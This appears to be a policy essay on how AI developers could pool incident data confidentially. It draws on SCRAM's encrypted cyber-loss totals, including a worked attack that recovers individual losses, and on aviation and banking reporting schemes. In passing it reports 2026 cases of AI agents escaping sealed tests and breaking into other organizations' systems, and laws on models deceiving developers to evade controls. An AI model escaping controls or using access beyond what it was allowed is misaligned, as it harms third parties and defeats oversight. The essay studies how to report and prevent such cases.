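After the pilot, the team hoped to recruit 70 or 80 companies from sectors such as electricity, finance and biotech. It later published two larger studies, one of 83 municipalities and one of 25 companies from a single sector. Those 25 companies had combined revenues of $23 billion, slightly less than the average revenue of one company in the pilot. SCRAM grew by recruiting smaller organizations, which a pool of frontier AI developers could hardly do.

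The municipalities had a different reason to take part. *Continuous Measured Improvement* (Baral, 2022) proposed that Massachusetts offer affordable insurance against catastrophic cyber losses to municipalities that committed to good security practices. The state would use SCRAM to combine their loss data and decide what help to provide.

In *Municipal cyber risk modeling using cryptographic computing to inform cyber policymaking* (2024), Baral, Reynolds and colleagues used data from 83 contributors to estimate how often incidents happened, how much an organization should expect to lose given its defenses, and which defenses mattered most. They recommended spending first on the least secure municipalities, where each dollar would reduce risk the most.

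Weitzner (2024) reports in *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters* that a municipality had a 1.6% chance of a significant incident each year. The average loss per incident was $157,688, so the expected annual loss was about $2,523. Municipalities scored 80 out of 100 for backups but only 28 for incident response.

The figures on defenses seem fairly solid, since every municipality could answer every question. The figures on losses are based on much less data. At an incident rate of 1.6% a year, 83 municipalities would have about 1.3 incidents a year in total, so the average loss probably comes from a handful of cases.

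### Twenty-five firms and four incidents

The study of 25 companies had the same problem. The companies all belonged to one information sharing and analysis organization, which Reynolds and colleagues don't name. Each company rated how fully it had implemented 22 security controls and reported incidents between January 2021 and June 2023 that had cost it more than $5,000. A company could attribute each incident to up to five controls, and the software divided the loss equally among them.

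Only three of the 25 companies reported any incidents, with four incidents in total costing $580,000. The participants had expected far larger losses, and several suspected that the study had attracted unusually secure firms. AI developers who volunteer for a pool could well be unusually secure too.

From these totals, Reynolds and colleagues built a model that each firm could use privately to forecast its own risk:

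$$R = P\times L\times G,\qquad G=e^{-4.796\,x}$$

P is the average number of incidents per firm per year, here 4/(25 × 2.5) = 0.064. L is the average loss of $145,000. G adjusts the result for a firm whose defenses are a fraction x better or worse than average, with more weight on the controls whose failures had cost the group money. For an average firm, G is 1 and the expected annual loss R is $9,280.

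SCRAM was supposed to hide the sizes of individual losses, but the researchers running it needed them to fit the curve for G and make the results useful. They used a version of the subtraction attack on their own participants to estimate the largest loss. They knew that two firms had each lost between $50,000 and $500,000 and the third between $5,000 and $50,000. They subtracted $50,000 from the total for the small loss and at least another $50,000 for the second-largest. That left at most about $480,000 for the largest, which they estimated at $450,000.

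### How a linear program recovers single losses

*Advancing SCRAM*, Magrefty's 2024 MIT thesis, turns this kind of guesswork into a systematic attack and shows that SCRAM's totals reveal sensitive information about individual participants. The attack uses a linear program, a standard way to find the largest or smallest value of a quantity under a set of constraints. The attacker treats every firm's entries as unknowns and every published total as an equation they must satisfy. Known limits, such as losses not being negative, become inequalities. The attacker then finds the smallest and largest values that one firm's entry could have. If the two are equal, the attacker knows the entry exactly.

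The table of losses in *Mind the Gap* is small enough to attack by hand. (The calculation here is not Magrefty's.) The $580,000 in losses was blamed on failures in five areas: evaluating employees' skills ($325,000), training ($90,000), testing backups ($75,000), storing backups offline ($75,000), and multifactor authentication ($15,000).

Assume that each of the three firms blamed a single set of controls for everything it lost. Because the software divides losses equally, one firm must have contributed $15,000 to every control it blamed, and another $75,000. Together these two shares make up the $90,000 for training. The only thing left to work out is whether either of these firms also blamed employee skills, which gives four possibilities:

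| Firm that blamed multifactor authentication | Firm that blamed backups | Third firm |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $225,000 | $325,000 |
| $45,000 | $225,000 | $310,000 |
| $30,000 | $300,000 | $250,000 |
| $45,000 | $300,000 | $235,000 |

All four rows fit the published loss ranges. The third firm can find its own loss in the last column and see exactly what the other two lost, without colluding with anyone. Either of the others can narrow the list to two rows. SCRAM also calculates how many times each control failed across the four incidents, and if the count for employee skills were one or four, even an outsider could narrow the list to one row.

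If the firm with two incidents blamed different controls for each, more combinations are possible. But no single incident can have cost more than $325,000, because an equal split of anything larger would exceed the total for at least one control. The researchers' figure of $450,000 could therefore be right only if it combined two incidents. Hiding the individual losses made the model less accurate, and much of the hidden information could still be worked out from the totals.

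### Deniable privacy

Pence (2022), in *Beyond Cryptography*, had already looked for an alternative to differential privacy to protect SCRAM's counts, because SCRAM had few contributors and its users could tolerate little noise.

In the first pool, one company could change each of the 171 adoption counts by one. By the formulas used earlier, protecting its full set of answers at ε = 1 would require geometric noise with a standard deviation of about 242 on every count, even with a trusted curator. Gaussian noise would lower the standard deviation to about 71 for δ = 10⁻⁶, but that is still far larger than the true counts, which lie between 0 and 6.

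Pence proposes an alternative, deniable privacy, and concludes that it strikes the right balance between accuracy and privacy for SCRAM. In a simple version of the idea, which may be weaker than Pence's formal one, a published count must leave both "yes" and "no" possible for each contributor, so that every contributor can deny its answer.

A count can sometimes pass this test without added noise. If three of six companies have adopted a measure, an outsider can't be certain about any of them, but if all six have, none of them can deny it. Every company in the first pool reported blocking unauthorized ports, though few companies would mind people knowing that they claimed to have a standard defense.

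Colluders make the test much harder to pass. Suppose k of n contributors answered yes, and up to t of them share their answers. If all the companies that answered yes are in the coalition, its members know that everyone else answered no. The reverse happens if everyone who answered no is in the coalition. To rule out both, the count must satisfy

$$t+1\;\le\;k\;\le\;n-t-1$$

The following table shows which counts would be safe to publish under this rule.

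| Contributors | One curious member | Two colluders | Four colluders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2–3 | none | none |
| 6 | 2–4 | 3 | none |
| 25 | 2–23 | 3–22 | 5–20 |
| 83 | 2–81 | 3–80 | 5–78 |

The deniability that is easy to provide for 83 municipalities is nearly impossible to provide for five AI developers. If each developer independently had a 20% chance of an incident in some category, the count would be 2 or 3 only about a quarter of the time. The pool would have to withhold every other count, including whenever just one developer had an incident. Public disclosures have the same effect as collusion, so once two of the five developers had announced their incidents, no exact count would be safe to release.

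Deniability also doesn't limit how suspicious a reader can become. With a count of 3 out of 5, a developer that answered no knows that three of its four rivals answered yes. With no other information, it will think each rival 75% likely to have had an incident. Any of the four can still deny it, but a customer or journalist who heard those odds might not believe the denial.

### Flipped answers and clustered figures

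Magrefty also considers existing privacy methods inadequate for small datasets and proposes two new ones. The first, integer-binary randomized response, converts a number into yes-or-no questions so that participants can use the randomized response described earlier. For example, a developer could say whether it had more than five incidents instead of submitting its incident count.

If each of the five developers answered only whether it had more than five incidents, it would need to give the wrong answer 27% of the time at ε = 1. After correction for the expected errors, the estimated number of developers above that threshold would have a standard deviation of about 2.1. This is better than the 3.0 when each developer posts a count with geometric noise, but worse than the 1.4 when the noise is drawn jointly. If each developer randomizes its own answer, the guarantee holds even when the other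 four collude.

The method becomes much less accurate when the developers ask more than one question. Asking 20 such questions at a combined ε of 1 would raise the standard deviation of each answer to about 45, although the true answer can only be between 0 and 5. A single question works better in a large group. With 83 municipalities, the standard deviation would be about 9, or 11% of the group.

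Magrefty's second method groups similar figures into clusters and publishes summary statistics for each cluster. In the earlier example of 12, 7, 20, 3 and 9 incidents, the pool might put 3 and 7 in one cluster and 9, 12 and 20 in another, then publish averages of 5 and 13.7. Readers would learn that some developers had many more incidents than others, without learning which.

If the averages are exact, however, the developer with 3 incidents can work out that the other member of its cluster had 7. The developers with 9 and 12 can combine their figures to work out that the third member of theirs had 20. A cluster is safe only while at least two of its members don't collude, and a pool of five can't form many clusters of a reasonable size. Magrefty's privacy goals also include preventing "predicate singling out", in which an attacker uses the output to write a description that fits exactly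 one participant. With five developers, "had more than 15 incidents" might be such a description.

### What AI developers could borrow from SCRAM

SCRAM's encryption would suit AI developers well. Large companies trusted it with losses they wanted to keep secret, and a quarterly table would need only the same simple sums. Data entry would need more care, because with five developers, one badly formatted submission would spoil a fifth of the data. The later version of SCRAM checks each file before upload, but the researchers still can't look at individual entries to correct them.

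Exact totals are more dangerous for AI developers than they were for SCRAM's participants, because everyone would know which five companies were in the developers' pool. Someone who works out that a firm in the 25-company study lost $325,000 still doesn't know which firm it was, or even which industry organization it belonged to.

The companies in SCRAM were also reporting attacks in which they were the victims. That can be embarrassing, but it is very different from reporting that your own model broke into someone else's systems. The companies' willingness to contribute to SCRAM is therefore only weak evidence that AI developers would do the same. Legal protection might help. Weitzner proposes shielding firms from liability if they invest enough in security, judged partly by losses at similar firms. But such a benchmark could also help a plaintiff show that a developer's precautions were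 worse than its competitors'.

Cyber losses also have a common unit, money, which AI incidents lack. SCRAM could add the losses from a ransomware attack to those from a failure of employee training, and then rank the failures by cost. A count of AI incidents would treat Claude's 20 visa applications, its false tip to the Philadelphia police and its intrusions into other organizations' systems as equally serious. Recording each incident's cost to the developer would miss most of the harm, which fell on other people. Adding up severity ratings wouldn't work either, since a total of 6 could mean six trivial incidents or two serious ones.

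The developers could instead follow SCRAM's use of loss ranges and count the incidents at each level of severity, if they could agree on the levels. This would keep the noise manageable. At ε = 1, hiding a single $325,000 loss requires noise with a standard deviation of about $460,000, while hiding one incident in a table of counts requires noise with a standard deviation of only about 1.4 incidents in each count.

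SCRAM's questions about defenses may be the part most worth copying. The developers could count how many of them verify that a test environment is sealed before each run, or search old logs after a competitor announces an incident. Every developer can answer such questions, even if it hasn't found any incidents, and admitting to a missing safeguard is less damaging than admitting to a break-in. But the answers would need checking. All the companies in the first SCRAM study said they blocked unauthorized ports, and in early 2026 Anthropic would probably have said that its test environments were sealed.

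## What a trusted intermediary can do that a noisy total cannot

SCRAM worked because nobody could read any individual company's answers. In most incident-sharing schemes, companies instead send full reports to a trusted intermediary, which reads them and decides what to pass on. Irregular played this role informally in July 2026, when it warned OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic. It could do so only because it knew what had gone wrong, which a noisy total would not have shown.

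### Where AI developers can report incidents now

AI developers already have several channels, though two of them are still being designed.

| Channel | What companies report | Who reads it | How it stays confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Model flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Member companies | Members agree to limits on its use |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange (draft) | Security incidents and near misses | An independent body | Confidential reporting, with few details so far |
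| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | A state office, which may pass reports on | Exempt from public records requests |
| EU AI Act | "Serious incidents" | The EU's AI Office | Confidentiality rules in the act |
| US federal process | Incidents and near misses in which an AI agent escapes its controls | Federal agencies | Legal protections still under discussion |

The first is the closest to an industry pool. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed the agreement in March 2025 and may use what they receive only for safety and security. The Forum's February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, states that members have exchanged security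 vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), but it doesn't state how much they shared. Neither document explains whether members learn which company an item came from.

All four developers that disclosed break-ins in 2026 are members of the Forum. Yet Anthropic started its search after OpenAI's public announcement, and OpenAI heard about the faulty test from Irregular. This is weak evidence against the Forum, because its exchanges are confidential and may have helped in ways that outsiders can't see. The agreement also may not clearly cover such cases, since an internet connection left open by mistake is a flaw in a test rather than in a model.

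The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a neutral body that would collect reports in confidence, notify affected organizations, look for recurring failures and publish reusable tests and detection rules. The proposal came out on August 4 as a request for comments, and SAFE was not yet operating. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data* reports that the alliance behind it includes more than 120 organizations. The companies named as the proposal's main drafters include Hugging Face, a victim of one of the 2026 break-ins, but none of the four developers whose models were responsible for those break-ins.

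California's channel is mandatory but much narrower. Under SB 53, as published on Counsel Stack, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report need only give the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, an official at the state office that receives the reports, said at a hearing on August 10 that the breach of Hugging Face fell below the reporting threshold. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains how the law could exclude it. Three of the law's four categories of reportable incidents require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside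 a test designed to elicit such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena consider the risk condition the hardest to meet, because nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited.

New York and Illinois have laws with essentially the same definition, which take effect at the start of 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that no breakout so far has clearly met that definition. OpenAI itself has called for California to strengthen its law.

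From January 1, 2027, the state office must also produce an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. SB 53 sets no minimum number of contributors for these totals and doesn't require the office to add noise to them. If only one or two incidents qualify in a year, adding them up will hide very little about each one.

In Europe, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, although Fischer and Presta say it is unclear whether OpenAI was required to. The AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. A body that reads reports can at least notice when one is inadequate and ask for more.

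The US federal process is still taking shape. Hoefer reports that the White House's task force told developers in October 2026 to disclose incidents immediately, and later asked Emil Michael, a senior defense official, to design a process for doing so. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) added ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government and affected parties. Michael described progress on national reporting standards at a meeting on November 12, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026).

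A memo dated December 7 then gave federal agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reports of cyber incidents and to propose ways of reducing companies' liability for them. Stan (2026) notes in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* that companies would still have to fix the vulnerabilities they report. Developers can't count on the older Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protected companies that shared information about threats. Press accounts conflict on its status. Constantin wrote in November that it would expire in December, while Stan wrote in December that its liability protections had lapsed in January.

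### How aviation persuaded pilots to report

The Linux Foundation cites NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as an example of what SAFE could achieve. The system grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514, which hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their approach clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn those at other airlines.

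The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting program in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which doesn't regulate pilots, began receiving the reports instead.

Each aviation safety report sent to NASA has a separate identification strip with the reporter's name and contact details. Expert analysts read the report and can call the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the strip with a time stamp and keeps no record of the name. Before adding the report to a public database, it also removes or generalizes dates, places and other details that could identify someone. If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

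Reporters also get legal protection. FAA regulations forbid the agency from using the reports in enforcement. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it will usually waive the penalty if the violation was unintentional, the person has had no other violation in the past five years, and they can prove with the stamped strip that they filed a report within ten days.

AI developers would benefit less from the same rules. The protection excludes accidents and crimes, and NASA passes those reports on with the names attached. By analogy, the protection would cover a report about a model that almost escaped from a test, but perhaps not one about a model that broke into a real company. Removing names would also protect five developers less than it protects pilots, because pilots send in many thousands of reports a year, while the developers' reports would describe recognizable models and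 tests.

NASA's database also cannot show how common a problem is, because people choose what to report. NASA tried to fill this gap by surveying more than 20,000 pilots, but in 2007 it refused a request for the results, partly because they might damage public confidence in airlines and hurt the airlines' business. It released an edited version after public criticism. An intermediary that decides what to release can also withhold information the public ought to have.

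The EU's Regulation 376/2014 makes reporting mandatory for listed safety events, normally within 72 hours, and adds a voluntary channel for the rest. It keeps personal details out of the official databases and protects employees from punishment by their employers, except for willful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk. It also sets deadlines for analyzing the risks that reports reveal. However, it mainly protects the person who reports, while a pool of AI developers needs to protect the company as well.

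### How banks exchange their losses

Banks give confidential loss records directly to an intermediary called ORX. The association, founded in 2002, collects records of operational losses, such as those from fraud, system failures and legal settlements. Its members, about 100 banks and insurers, submit every loss of at least €20,000 in a common format. ORX combines the records, removes the banks' names and returns the data to the members.

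ORX gives its members individual losses, while SCRAM gives only totals, so ORX members can see how often very large losses occur. They have to trust ORX with their figures, but they don't need noise large enough to hide a loss of millions.

Removing a bank's name from a loss record doesn't always hide which bank it was. In January 2008, Société Générale announced that it had lost €4.9 billion to unauthorized trading. Anyone who saw an anonymous record of a trading loss that size from that month would know whose it was. This does little harm when the loss is already public, but the few insiders who know about an unusual, unannounced loss could identify the bank in the same way. A hundred member banks give one another some cover for ordinary losses, but five AI developers couldn't do the same for one another.

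Banks also had a regulatory reason to take part. Under Basel II, a bank that used its own model to calculate capital for operational risk had to include data on other firms' losses. Regulators have since moved away from those models, but by then the exchange was well established. AI developers have no comparable incentive to contribute, although regulators could create one, for example by accepting membership as evidence of good safety practice.

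ORX also runs a separate news service about losses that are already public, so members can read what happened in a known case without anyone having to write a confidential narrative. AI developers could usefully do the same with the Hugging Face breach and the other incidents they have disclosed.

### Four tasks compared

| Task | Intermediary with full reports | Distributed noisy total |
|---|---|---|
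| Warn others of an urgent flaw | One report is enough | Noise hides a single report |
| Find root causes | Analysts can ask questions and compare cases | Shows only the categories chosen in advance |
| Measure trends | Can remove duplicates, but misses unfiled reports | Fairly accurate if everyone counts honestly and in the same way |
| Withstand a breach or subpoena | One archive can expose every member | No central archive of exact counts |

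Speed matters most for warnings, and an intermediary can send one after a single case. A total for the third quarter of 2026 would have come out in October at the earliest, more than two months after OpenAI's announcement. Weekly totals would come out sooner, but each would contain fewer incidents and the same amount of noise.

The intermediary does have to receive the first report, though. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google confirmed its three intrusions only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked. A confidential channel might have encouraged both companies to report earlier, but it couldn't have forced them to.

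For root causes, the problem with a count is more basic than noise. Let c(D) be the table of true counts for a set of reports D. Suppose D′ contains different reports but has the same number in every category. Since the procedure M uses only the counts,

$$c(D)=c(D')\quad\Rightarrow\quad \Pr(M(D)\in S)=\Pr(M(D')\in S)$$

for every set S of possible results. The published table therefore can't help anyone tell D from D′, even if there is no noise at all.

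In the 2026 cases, OpenAI's models exploited a software flaw, while Claude used an open connection. Both incidents belong under "model reached the internet from a sealed test", but the first calls for a patch and the second for a better check of the network settings. The pool could split the category by cause, but only for causes that were already known.

Many failures don't have a simple fix. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, the security specialist Jacob Krell points out that when a model uses access it shouldn't have, there may be no patch to issue. Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails rarely makes the news. In such cases, other developers need a description of how the agent behaved.

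Even the company responsible for an incident may not know everything that happened. The law firm Thompson Coburn (2026) notes that OpenAI and Hugging Face had to combine their information to understand the breach. An intermediary could do this for several companies at once if they gave it enough access. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the breach with OpenAI's permission, could examine only 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular behavior in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked. GovAI recommends that serious incidents be investigated independently and that rules specify what data developers must preserve.

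A noisy total is best suited to tracking trends. An intermediary can also count incidents, and if it added one draw of noise before publishing, its total would be as accurate as the best distributed version. It could also recognize that several reports describe one fault in a shared test. But developers may send it fewer reports than they would include in an encrypted count, and the share they report may change. Suppose the true number of incidents stays at 50 a quarter while new legal protection raises the share that developers report from 60% to 80%. The intermediary's count rises from 30 to 40, and a reader could mistake better reporting for a one-third increase in incidents. Noise at ε = 1 would distort the count much less, by about ±3, but an encrypted count could mislead readers in the same way if developers leave incidents out.

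The central archive is the intermediary's main weakness. As a hypothetical example, suppose each developer and the intermediary independently have a 2% chance a year of losing their incident records to hackers. Each developer's annual risk rises from 2% to just under 4%, because its reports now sit in two places. Over ten years there is an 18% chance that someone breaks into the archive, which would expose all five developers at once. The archive would also be a more attractive target than any one company's records, so its real risk might well be higher.

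Courts pose a similar danger. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, but that does not by itself protect them from a court order. The state's attorney general may also pass reports to other parts of government, and Mission Local reports that the attorney general is investigating the OpenAI hack. Aviation cases don't settle whether courts will keep such reports confidential. US airlines run their own confidential reporting programs for employees, separate from NASA's. In 1997 a federal court gave reports from these programs limited protection in a lawsuit over a crash near Cali, Colombia, but in 2008 another court ordered Comair to hand over reports after a crash in Kentucky.

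NASA's practice of returning the identification strip protects reporters well, because a court can't obtain a name from NASA that NASA no longer has. An intermediary for AI incidents could likewise delete full reports once it had written up the lesson. But it then couldn't reexamine old cases when a new one revealed a connection, and it might have a legal duty to keep the evidence.

A distributed total avoids most of this risk because the pool doesn't create another copy of the incident records. Hackers or courts may still obtain the records each developer keeps.

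### Combining the two

Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymize and aggregate the incident reports they give to governments, but they don't discuss adding noise. None of the channels described above combines an intermediary with distributed noise, so the design here is new.

Developers would send the intermediary full reports as soon as they found an incident. Its staff could ask questions, compare cases and warn the other developers, describing the fault and the fix without identifying the company involved. They would delete the developer's name, and later the full report, as soon as the law allowed.

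Each quarter, the developers would also count all the incidents they found, including those they chose not to report in full. They would add up the counts together with jointly drawn noise, using a method that needs only one honest developer. The intermediary would see the noisy total but hold no keys and no part of the noise, so a breach of its systems wouldn't reveal the individual counts.

Comparing the intermediary's report count with the noisy total would show roughly how many incidents it was missing. If it has 30 reports for the quarter and the noisy total is 51, then at ε = 1 there are probably 18 to 24 incidents it hasn't seen. If that number kept growing, the developers would know that the intermediary was losing their confidence or that its forms were too much work. The intermediary should make this comparison privately, because publishing the exact number of reports would allow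 the subtraction attacks that the noise is meant to prevent.

The comparison can also reveal more than a developer expects. If the intermediary knows that four of the five developers have reported everything, it can attribute all of the roughly 21 missing incidents to the fifth. Widening the protected band to five incidents would raise the noise to about ±15, so the missing number could be from 6 to 36. That would protect the fifth developer better but make the comparison much less useful. If the developers trust the intermediary, they should probably keep the smaller noise, since it already reads their most sensitive reports.

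The noise also can't protect an incident that the intermediary describes in a warning, so a developer would have to accept that rivals may recognize it.

It isn't obvious who should act as the intermediary. The Frontier Model Forum already has legal agreements and secure channels, but its members are the companies whose failures it would examine, and SpaceXAI isn't one of them. Like NASA, NIST has no power to punish those who report to it, though the October guidance also directs reports to the NSA and CISA. SAFE promises independence, but a private body can't give immunity to the companies that report to it. Either NIST or SAFE would probably need a new law that limits how regulators and plaintiffs can use the reports.

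If the developers build only one part, it should be the intermediary. Even one with just a few experienced investigators could have passed on the lesson of the faulty test in 2026, and the developers could add the encrypted count later.
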